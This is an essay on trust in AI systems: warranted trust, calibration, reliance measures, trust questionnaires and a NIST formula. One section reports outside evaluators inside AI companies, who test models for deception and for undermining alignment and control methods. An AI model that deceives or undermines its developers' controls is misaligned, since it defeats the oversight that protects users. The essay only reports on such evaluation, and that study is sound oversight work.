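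Bareis also concludes that people need institutions to do the checking, but has less confidence in the institutions. Any AI product depends on a network of executives, designers, engineers, data workers and platforms, and no user can monitor them all. Regulators could do it for them, but the companies are trying to influence those regulators. According to figures Bareis cites, large technology firms spend over €97 million a year lobbying EU institutions, and industry took part in 73 of 98 European Commission meetings on the AI Act in 2023 (about 74%, not the 86% Bareis gives). Meetings don't prove influence, but Bareis also cites reports that industry got a binding assessment of fundamental rights reduced to transparency rules for general-purpose models. People who suspect such deals may come to distrust government in general as well as the product.

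Trust in AI also depends on the narratives told about it. Governments present AI as a race they must not lose and as a remedy for problems such as climate change, and people may feel betrayed if it doesn't solve them. Bareis thinks "trustworthy AI" is a narrative of this kind. Engineers can take the term to mean robustness while lawyers take it to mean respect for rights, so the Commission can present a contested law as a consensus. Broniatowski and colleagues think a loose term helps groups cooperate. Bareis worries that it hides which group won, and wants officials to state openly who gains and who loses from each compromise.

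### What a well-meaning company can get wrong

An honest, well-run supplier that is devoted to patients has reason to look for errors in its products, but it may not find them all. It could still sell a triage tool that misses serious infections in toddlers because its data included too few toddlers. A less scrupulous rival might have a better tool.

Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust" in technology, in which people rely on the product and trust its supplier. People can do one without the other. For example, someone may dislike a company's values and still use its software because it works. Trust can also transfer from a familiar company to an unfamiliar product. This saves effort, since most people know more about the big technology companies than about any particular model. But a company's success with a search engine is weak evidence that it can build a system to diagnose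 pneumonia.

Testing the system avoids this mistake. A hospital can run two triage tools on the same thousand patient records and count the serious cases each one misses, without judging either supplier's character. A regulator can write a maximum error rate into a rule more easily than a requirement for good faith. Angel concedes that technical trustworthiness is easier to standardise and audit.

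Test results apply only to the version tested. When the supplier updates the software, or when nurses notice a pattern of errors, a hospital needs to know whether the supplier will test again, warn its other customers and fix the fault. A hospital can concentrate on the tool during a one-month trial, but before signing a ten-year contract it should look just as hard at the supplier.

Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, try to avoid choosing between the system and the organisations behind it by treating an AI system as a distributed system within an institution. For triage, this would plausibly include the nurses and the procedure for overruling a recommendation as well as the software. On their account, the system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally relevant facts of the decision, and publicly provides evidence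 of both. They limit the account to systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm, such as a loan or parole. They want to avoid the category objection without calling every reliable tool trustworthy.

When a patient speaks little English, the main complaint on the form may be wrong, and the software cannot detect this. If the nurse can, and the hospital expects nurses to call an interpreter and correct the form, the system as a whole responds to the relevant fact. Under this definition, transparency also belongs on the usual lists because an institution needs it to show that the other two conditions hold.

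The narrow scope seems to leave out Nyrup's example of a video feed that makes people angry, which is one drawback. Another is that combining the parts can obscure which one failed. After a death, the supplier might blame the nurses, who might blame the software, so the hospital would still need separate tests and a named person responsible for each part. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, also holds that trust in AI concerns the whole arrangement of people, data and technology, but warns that users may hear "trustworthy" as a promise about the answer on their screen.

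### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies began to let outsiders work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. But many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Some of the worst risks could arise while the company is using a model internally, long before releasing it.

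Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, was receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their risk assessments but can require some redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the older terms allowed Anthropic both to veto assessments and to require redactions, although it redacted nothing from that review.

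Anthropic made far more use of its powers in November, when METR reported on whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to notice dangers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR's team studied internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees over eleven weeks, most of them before the October announcement. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

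OpenAI's arrangement has more partners and tighter limits. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff will review the tests OpenAI runs for problems such as deception, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but does not pay Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control them.

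| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors can examine | Internal tools and data, with access like an employee's | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs, for six weeks | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits, for four months |
| What they can publish | Risk assessments, and whether their findings depended on redacted material | Findings about released models, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | Reports on their findings and on the limits of their work |
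| What the company can keep out | Certain confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information |

METR's November work provides evidence about Anthropic, but little about whether to trust the company's model, Claude, with a particular job. A hospital could not use it to judge how well Claude sorts patients. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible but more reassuring than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated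 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks had been low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic was not fully frank in August, but it then gave outsiders the means to find this out and let them publish criticism. A reader who cannot see the redacted material also has to trust METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to merit that trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

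OpenAI's assessors have not yet given people reason to trust the company or its models, because Transluce's six-week assessment does not start until early December. Their findings could eventually give people better reasons to believe or doubt OpenAI's test results for released models. They will reveal less about models used only internally, where Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, but the public will not.

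The programme's terms are some evidence about OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is "not comparable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. If being trustworthy means keeping commitments, as Hawley holds, the shortfall counts against OpenAI unless it grants the broader access that it and Transluce intend for early 2027.

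Neither arrangement gives assessors the authority that Knowles and Richards think public trust requires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Legal powers would not solve the problem that Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way of checking it, but auditors assessing the risk of losing control of AI seldom have either. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that more people can argue about what it means.

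In November a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads the company's UK office, refused on 4 December because the missing details could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees and the committee keeps the report secret, someone outside Anthropic and METR will be able to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions without competitors learning the details.

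## When trust in a system is warranted

A system that deserves trust can still get it by luck, as when a nurse trusts it because its screen looks professional. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines warranted trust in a way that excludes such luck and suggests how to test for it.

### Trust in a contract

On their account, trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep a particular contract. This idea comes from Hawley's view that trust depends on commitment. The contract can be any useful behaviour that someone expects of the system, such as ranking patients accurately or keeping their data private, and need not be a promise or a legal document. A system is trustworthy with regard to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if they believe it can keep the contract and accept being vulnerable to what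 it does. A machine can meet this definition without goodwill, so the account avoids the category objection, but only by using "trustworthy" in a less demanding sense than Hatherley or Ryan would.

To be vulnerable, a person must think that something bad could happen. A loan officer who uses AI credit scores might lend to someone who never repays. Jacovi and colleagues therefore doubt that experiments on trivial tasks measure trust. They considered seven datasets that researchers use to study explanations of language models. Only two or three had a task laborious enough for people to depend on the system and serious enough for a mistake to matter.

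Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends more on knowing when it will be right than on its average accuracy. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and a credit-scoring model is correct for 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. A loan officer who learns how accuracy differs between the groups knows when to expect a correct score, and can use the scores for salaried applicants and ignore the rest.

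They treat the EU expert group's seven requirements as a source of useful contracts, and match each one with documents and methods of analysis that could help people judge whether a system keeps it. They could name neither documents nor methods for a fallback plan or accessible design, so users would have little basis for trusting a company that promises these things.

### Where warranted trust comes from

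Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change a person's trust. Trust based on a polished screen fails this test, because making the model worse would leave the screen as attractive as before. The screen is still some evidence of quality, since developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and accurate models.

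People can therefore place unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system and never be let down. Sociologists usually consider trust between people justified if the trusted person did what was expected. Jacovi and colleagues think this standard is unsuitable for machines. With people, it is hard to separate ability and intention from bad luck, since a capable friend who intends to help might catch a cold. A machine has no intentions, and its abilities are easier to establish.

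A system's trustworthiness can lead people to trust it in two ways. One is through its reasoning, as when a doctor supports a diagnosis by citing respectable studies. Jacovi and colleagues call this intrinsic trust. It requires the user to understand how the system actually reached its answer and to judge that the process fits their idea of good reasoning. For example, a user may reasonably think that the number of commas in a text should not affect a judgement about its content. But a simple model is not enough if the user knows nothing about the subject. A layperson might easily follow a small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease but could not tell whether its branches made sense.

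Observed behaviour can also warrant trust, as when a doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. This extrinsic trust amounts to trust in whoever or whatever evaluated the system. The evaluation might be an expert's opinion, a record of performance in use, or a set of test cases with known answers. Test cases can target a specific contract, such as equal accuracy for patients of different races. They are good evidence only if they resemble the cases the system will handle, if conditions haven't changed much since the test, and if the score measures whether the system meets the contract.

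Many engineers hope that explanations will produce trust by the first route. *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) argues that explainability is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust that are inappropriate for AI, but unnecessary for the appropriate kinds. This seems right for a nurse with a full waiting room, who can learn more from the tool's error rate among similar patients than from its inner workings. The tool's reasoning matters more when there is little test data. If a hospital had records of only nine patients with a rare condition, a doctor who saw that the tool was relying on their postcodes would have good reason to distrust it, even if it had classified all nine correctly.

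### Making the system worse on purpose

Jacovi and colleagues base a three-step experiment on their definition. Researchers measure users' trust, change how trustworthy the system is, and measure trust again. They could improve the system, but secretly making it worse reveals more because it shows whether users would notice a danger.

Here is how a hospital might do this with the triage tool, using invented numbers. Sixty nurses work through old patient records on a simulator and learn the correct urgency level after each case. The tool is right 90% of the time, and the nurses' average trust is 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then secretly reduce the tool's accuracy to 60% for half the nurses. If trust falls to 55 in that half and stays at 80 in the other, the tool's performance was causing much of the trust. If trust stays at 80 in both halves, the nurses are trusting something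 else, perhaps the screen or the hospital's reputation.

The second result would not always mean that the trust was unwarranted. Suppose a nurse trusts the tool because an independent laboratory tested it thoroughly last month. If a hidden fault appears today, the nurse's trust might hardly change, especially if the nurse never learns what happened to the patients. But if the tool had been bad last month, it would have failed the laboratory's test, and the nurse would never have trusted it. To test this nurse's trust, researchers would have to worsen the tool before the laboratory evaluated it. Worsening it afterwards shows how well users detect a new fault, which hospitals also need to know.

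The definition is also easy to satisfy. It requires only that some change in the system could change the user's trust, and almost any nurse would lose trust in a tool that put every heart attack patient at the back of the queue. Jacovi and colleagues partly address this by using the size of the change in trust to measure how much of that trust is warranted.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that trustworthiness can cause trust without justifying its level. Suppose a tool's accuracy dropped from 90% to 45% and a nurse's trust in it fell only from 95 to 90. The tool's performance would have had some effect on the nurse's trust, but the nurse would still trust it far too much. They also think it is too extreme to say that only warranted trust is ethically desirable, since unwarranted trust may occasionally benefit everyone involved. An example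 might be a frightened patient who calms down because the hospital looks modern.

### How much trust, in what, and when

Engineers studied how much to trust machines long before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes three ways trust can match or fail to match what a machine can do.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its automated navigation system too much. When the system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first error overtrust and the second distrust, although many philosophers reserve "distrust" for an active belief that the other party will fail.

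Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A doctor who gives trust scores of 75 and 65 to two tools that are right 95% and 55% of the time has ranked them correctly but greatly understated the difference between them. People seem to vary a lot in resolution. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust followed a machine's capability closely while other people's hardly changed. They also cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of a machine's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs more research. If they are right, warning everyone to trust machines less could be a mistake.

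Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and colleagues quote, trusts a word processor with simple documents but expects it to crash when a document is long and full of images. He also becomes wary of many functions after every upgrade. A nurse with such specific trust in the triage tool would rely on it less for small children than for adults, and less on a night when half the blood-pressure readings were missing.

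Trust can be well calibrated overall and still be too general to be useful. Suppose two thirds of the patients in a waiting room are adults and the rest are children. An AI tool is right for 95% of the adults and 50% of the children, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A nurse who expects it to be right 80% of the time is calibrated for the whole group, but trusts it too little with adults and too much with children.

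Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, explain that calibration is harder to assess than to define because someone has to choose which contracts matter, measure how well the system keeps them, and measure users' trust. They found no structured way to do this beyond simple contracts such as stated accuracy. They also ask how to compare identical trust scores for a self-driving car when a mistake would cause a delay in one situation and kill a passenger in another.

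### Misplaced trust and distrust in medicine

People can trust or distrust a good system or a bad one, and their reason may or may not be related to how well the system works. The table gives an example of each for medical AI.

| | Reason connected with how the system works | Reason unconnected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a good system | It did well in trials on similar patients | It is convenient |
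| Trusting a bad system | Its advice for one patient matched the official guidelines | The patient has seen a lot of advertising for it |
| Distrusting a good system | It gave one patient strange advice | The patient is prejudiced against the religion of the developer's chief executive |
| Distrusting a bad system | Its developer trained it on data that left out the patient's ethnic group | The same prejudice |

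Only two of the eight entries, the first and last in the middle column, are sound. A hospital that judged only by results would also count the entries beside them as sound, since the patient who values convenience gets good advice and the prejudiced patient avoids bad advice. But neither habit is safe, because the first patient would also trust a convenient system that gave bad advice, and the second would refuse a good system if its chief executive belonged to a religion the patient disliked.

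The two remaining entries in the middle column are more forgivable mistakes. A patient who judges a system by one piece of advice has the right sort of evidence but too little of it. More evidence would probably correct this error, whereas a person swayed by advertising might not look at the evidence at all. A hospital that wants to correct misplaced trust therefore needs to ask people why they trust a tool, as well as how much.

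A patient who distrusts a good system mainly loses the benefit of its advice, but one who distrusts a good doctor because of the doctor's race also wrongs the doctor.

### Trusting without checking

Some philosophers think the best sign of trust is that people check less. Baier, in a passage that Ferrario quotes, wrote that trust "itself involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". For Ferrario and Loi, who build on this idea, a person trusts a system in the fullest sense when they believe it is trustworthy and, because of that belief, rely on it with little or no checking. *Caveat usor* (2023), a paper on vigilance towards AI, likens this approach to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's description of trust as "an unquestioning attitude".

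Belief and checking can come apart, which gives four kinds of doctor:

- The trained doctor has used the system many times, knows its typical errors and has good reason to check it very little.
- The careful doctor also has good reason to believe in the system but keeps checking, because even a good system makes obvious mistakes that a skilled person should catch.
- The naive doctor checks just as little as the trained one, but only because colleagues praised the system or it is easy to use.
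- The sceptical doctor started the job a few days ago, has no view of the system yet and checks everything.

An observer who recorded only how often doctors accepted the advice without checking it could not tell the trained doctor from the naive one. The reason for not checking matters too. A doctor who wants to check the system but isn't allowed to does not trust it in the full sense, even after reading about its excellent test results.

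Some evidence suggests that people who trust a system more check it less. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who trusted an AI system less made more use of the underlying evidence. "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one of them said. The effect was small, and because the finding is a correlation, it doesn't show that lowering people's trust would make them check more.

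If trusting a system means checking it less, a doctor who stays vigilant trusts it less. This is a problem for anyone who wants users to be both trusting and vigilant. The EU expert group, for example, wants explanations that build users' trust, but it also wants users to avoid relying on a system too much. Yet explanations can lower trust by helping users check a system. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about a possible skin cancer. The system is more accurate than the dermatologist on average, so overruling it seems risky. The dermatologist asks which parts of the image influenced the answer most, finds that they are far from the patch of skin in question, and decides to ignore the system. The explanation made the dermatologist trust this answer less and did nothing to make the algorithm more reliable.

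Ferrario and Loi's solution is that patients rely on a doctor who uses the algorithm, rather than on the algorithm alone. The doctor and algorithm together can be more reliable than the algorithm if the doctor catches some of its errors, and explanations may help with that. So patients can have good reason to trust the pair *because* the doctor does not fully trust the algorithm. Ferrario and Loi present this as an apparent paradox, which disappears once the patient's trust in the pair is distinguished from the doctor's trust in the algorithm.

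The solution works if doctors catch errors, but patients can rarely confirm that they do. Ferrario and Loi expect data on how well individual doctors use AI to be scarce and sensitive, and suggest explainability as a stand-in. Explainability is a weak stand-in because a doctor may never look at the explanation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents that write software. Some ask a person to approve a command whose effects the person can't realistically judge in the time available. The approval then satisfies the rule requiring it without protecting anyone. A hospital that tells nurses to stay vigilant should therefore give them time to look at the patient and something to compare the recommendation with.

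Users can be vigilant without checking everything equally. A nurse could accept most of the tool's recommendations for adults but examine every child for whom it recommends a low level of urgency. Lee and See's idea of specificity suggests this kind of selective trust. Inspectors can also do some of the checking. Ferrario and Loi wonder whether the public can have high trust in doctors' use of AI while institutions audit it, since control can express a lack of trust. But patients might check less because inspectors check more, which is roughly what Knowles and Richards expect.

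### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Many researchers have moved from trust to appropriate reliance, which is easier to observe. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and warns that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, and following advice is not always appropriate.

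Most of the experiments in the review have two stages. A person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces two measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined for this set-up in 2023:

- Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the right answer.
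- Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps the right answer.

A perfect user would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always obeyed the AI would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. Neither measure is enough alone, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with one other style, but were associated with lower relative self-reliance.

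Even together, reported trust and how often people switch to an AI's answer don't show whether trust in the system is warranted. In a hypothetical example, nurses use one of two AI systems to decide whether each of 100 patients needs urgent care. They report the same trust in both systems and, with either one, switch to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements, whether or not it is right.

| | System one | System two |
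|---|---|---|
| Nurse and AI both right at first | 50 | 45 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 15 |
| Only the nurse right | 10 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 15 |
| Right answers from nurses alone | 60 | 70 |
| Right answers from the AI alone | 80 | 60 |
| Relative AI reliance | 24 of 30 = 0.8 | 12 of 15 = 0.8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 2 of 10 = 0.2 | 5 of 25 = 0.2 |
| Right answers from nurses using the AI | 50 + 24 + 2 = 76 | 45 + 12 + 5 = 62 |

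System one raises the number of right answers from 60 to 76, while system two lowers it from 70 to 62. Yet trust and both measures of reliance are the same for both systems, as are two simpler measures that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines. With either system, the nurses switch to the AI's answer in 32 of 40 disagreements, and their final answer agrees with the AI's for 92 of 100 patients.

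The measures miss the difference because each is a share of its own group of cases, and the groups differ in size. The change in the number of right answers is:

(relative AI reliance × cases where only the AI is right) − ((1 − relative self-reliance) × cases where only the nurse is right)

For system one this is 0.8 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = 16, and for system two it is 0.8 × 15 − 0.8 × 25 = −8. If a researcher reported only 0.8 and 0.2, a hospital could not tell whether to buy the system.

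The two measures do show that the nurses accept the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, which is a fault in their judgement. If they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where only they were right, system two would raise the number of right answers from 70 to 77, even though it is less accurate than they are. Real users often find this difficult. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time, and explanations did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

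The goal of appropriate reliance can also conflict with getting the most right answers. Nurses who always followed system one would get 80 answers right, four more than in the example, but they would be exercising no judgement. Raees and Papangelis do not consider this appropriate reliance. Their position is sensible for a hospital that wants its nurses to keep their skills or expects the system to fail occasionally in some new way, though a patient being seen today might prefer the four extra right answers.

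Researchers have not agreed on how to score reliance. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some report the two kinds of success separately, while others add them up or take a ratio. Scoring is harder when a question has more than two possible answers, because the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, partly because people who work through a question themselves may learn something.

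All these measures also require a known right answer. Nurses don't have one when they make the decision, so a hospital can calculate the scores only later or in a simulation. For some advice, there may never be a known right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral questions, such as whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. It also cites earlier work showing that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

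### Who writes the contract

People can use the causal account to judge whether trust in a contract is warranted, but not whether the contract itself is good. Jacovi and colleagues begin with a definition of trust between people in which A believes that B will act in A's best interest. Their formal definition of trust in AI replaces this with a belief that the system will keep the contract, so it no longer mentions the user's interest.

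A teenager may trust Nyrup's addictive video feed to find videos worth watching to the end, and would trust it less if engineers secretly made its choices worse. This trust passes the causal test and may be perfectly calibrated, even though the teenager is losing sleep. The teenager needs a different contract, such as one that includes stopping at bedtime, but the company chooses what to build.

People affected by the same system may also want different contracts. A lender wants credit scores that predict defaults well on average, while an applicant doesn't want to be refused a loan they could have repaid. Even when everyone wants fairness, someone has to choose between conflicting measures of it, as in Loi's example of parole.

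Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state their contracts openly, so that users do not assume promises that nobody made. They add that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer. Both points help, but a developer who writes the contract can also make it narrow. A triage tool could meet a promise of 95% overall accuracy while being wrong about every toddler, if toddlers were only 2% of patients. The trust of users who expected more would then be unwarranted. Their model does not cover trust in the developer, because they regard that as trust between people, to which their definition of warranted trust does not apply.

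## Asking users and testing systems

A supplier that wants to show a hospital that its triage tool is trustworthy can ask nurses how much they trust it, or run it on old patient records and count how often it misjudges urgency. Only the error count is evidence about the tool, because the nurses' answers describe their own attitudes. A brochure may still present both as evidence of "trustworthiness", and researchers also confuse the two. In the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, most of the few papers that checked for trustworthiness did so with surveys.

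### How researchers built the standard questionnaire

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in AI is older than modern AI. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, developed it under a contract with the US Air Force, and most researchers cite the journal version of 2000. Earlier questionnaires had started from somebody's theory of trust. Jian and colleagues started from words:

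1. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust, and sorted 138 words from dictionaries and older questionnaires by whether they had anything to do with trust. After additions and deletions, 96 words remained.
2. A group of 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some of them had people in mind, some had automated systems, and some had trust in general.
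3. Thirty people compared 30 of the words in pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky", and rated how similar they were. There were 435 pairs, and the work took up to two hours.

The researchers then grouped the words that people had found similar and wrote statements to match. "Deception", "lie", "phony" and four other words became "The system is deceptive". The scale has twelve statements, five negative ("I am wary of the system") and seven positive ("The system is dependable"). Respondents rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Many researchers reverse the ratings for the negative statements and average all twelve into one trust score.

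The participants had rated words, and nobody had yet used the statements to rate a machine. The HRI Scale Database's expert review, *Trust in Automation* (2025), gives the scale 46% on a checklist for building questionnaires. The reviewers found no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity, and they could not tell whether Jian and colleagues had tried out the final statements. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the scale pushes answers towards the positive end. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unchanged, so some published trust scores are probably too high.

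### What the scale can detect

Two more recent studies tested the scale on AI, and it did better than its origins suggest. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave 270 Americans a short story about a self-driving car, a medical app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. In one version of the phone story, the last plan the assistant recommended had poor reception and too little data, while in the other the customer was happy with it. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 when the app had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly. For the car and the phone assistant, the difference was about 1.6 points.

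Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations, and did so better than age, education or a general tendency to trust machines. But people stated this intention on the same form a moment later, without having to get into the car, so the finding only connects one opinion with another.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed staged videos to 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one system that worked and one that failed. In the videos of failures, a car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and a chatbot said that 50 was bigger than 5,000. Average trust was 4.57 for the working chatbot and 2.00 for the failing one, and the results for the cars were similar.

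So the scale detects gross faults that people have just seen or read about. Neither study tested whether it would detect a hidden fault, and there is no reason to expect that it would. Suppose nurses use the unchecked triage tool from abroad, which underrates some serious illnesses, and rarely learn what happened to the patients they sent to wait. They could sincerely give "The system is reliable" a 6, but that rating would record their belief about the tool, even though the statement is worded as a fact about it.

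The hospital therefore can't learn anything about the system from a high score unless the people who gave it had good evidence. If they did, the hospital would do better to look at that evidence directly.

### One score or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because the words closest to trust were the furthest from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. That correlation was across words such as "honesty", which suggests trust but not distrust. A person can still trust a system in some respects and distrust it in others. When Scharowski and colleagues compared people's trust and distrust of the same system, the correlation was weaker, at −0.70.

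Two separate scores also fitted their data better than one, and they advise researchers never to combine the two. But the two-score version fell short on one of their three main measures of fit. They also concede that people may respond differently to negative statements, which could produce a second score even if there is no second attitude. McGrath and colleagues found two groups of statements too, but averaged all twelve statements and called the scale valid. The advice to keep the scores apart seems right even if the statistics are not conclusive, because a single average can hide a difference that matters to a hospital. The nurses in this example are invented.

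| | Trust (seven statements) | Distrust (five statements) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse on the first day with the tool, who has no view of it | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| A nurse who has used it for a year, relies on it for adults and has seen it fail with toddlers | 5.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The new nurse needs training, and the experienced one has found a fault that the supplier should hear about. A manager who saw only the two combined scores might send both nurses for training.

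### Thirty scales and the meaning of a 5

McGrath and colleagues cite a review that counted 30 separate scales for trust in technology, as well as many single questions. A questionnaire by Moritz Körber has 19 statements, which HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists, including "The developers are trustworthy" and "The system reacts unpredictably". Researchers may average all 19, in which case high trust in the developers can offset a poor rating of the system's predictability.

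*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) offers a scale for conversational agents, with 18 items on cognitive trust and nine on affective trust. Cognitive trust rests on evidence of what the agent can do, while affective trust is an emotional response to it. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which covers whether the system seems ethical and sincere. People may want to judge a chatbot on both, since it can be very capable and still tell them false things.

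Having more trust scales has not made the scores easier to interpret. Benk and colleagues ask what a 5 out of 7 means, how it differs from a 6, and whether that difference is the same size as the one between 4 and 5. They also doubt that the scores are much use to designers. If users give one type of explanation a higher trust score than another, a designer might adopt it, but the score alone doesn't show whether users ought to trust the system more.

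The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a questionnaire that avoids part of this problem by asking people to estimate how much of the time a robot will do certain things. Unlike a rating of 5 out of 7, an estimate of 80% can be checked by counting how often the robot succeeds.

### The NIST formula for trust

In March 2021 the American standards agency NIST published a draft that tried to turn users' trust into an equation. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that meeting technical requirements would not be enough for people to adopt AI, since each user decides whether to trust it. Their equation multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

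trust = the user's general readiness to trust AI × the system's usability × its perceived technical trustworthiness

Readiness to trust depends on things like personality, culture, age, gender and technical competence. Perceived technical trustworthiness is a sum over nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each of them contributes:

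weight × measured value ÷ risk

The weight is how much the characteristic matters to the user, as a share of all nine. The measured value is a percentage, and the risk of the situation runs from 1 to 10.

Stanton and Jensen compare a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care, with a risk of 10, and a student using a music recommender, with a risk of 2. Both systems are 90% accurate. The student gives accuracy 9 points out of 44, a weight of 0.20, so accuracy contributes 0.20 × 0.9 ÷ 2, or about 0.09. The doctor also gives it 9 points, but out of 65. The draft gives the weight as 0.12, although 9 out of 65 is 0.14. With either weight, accuracy contributes only about 0.01 for the doctor, mostly because the risk is higher.

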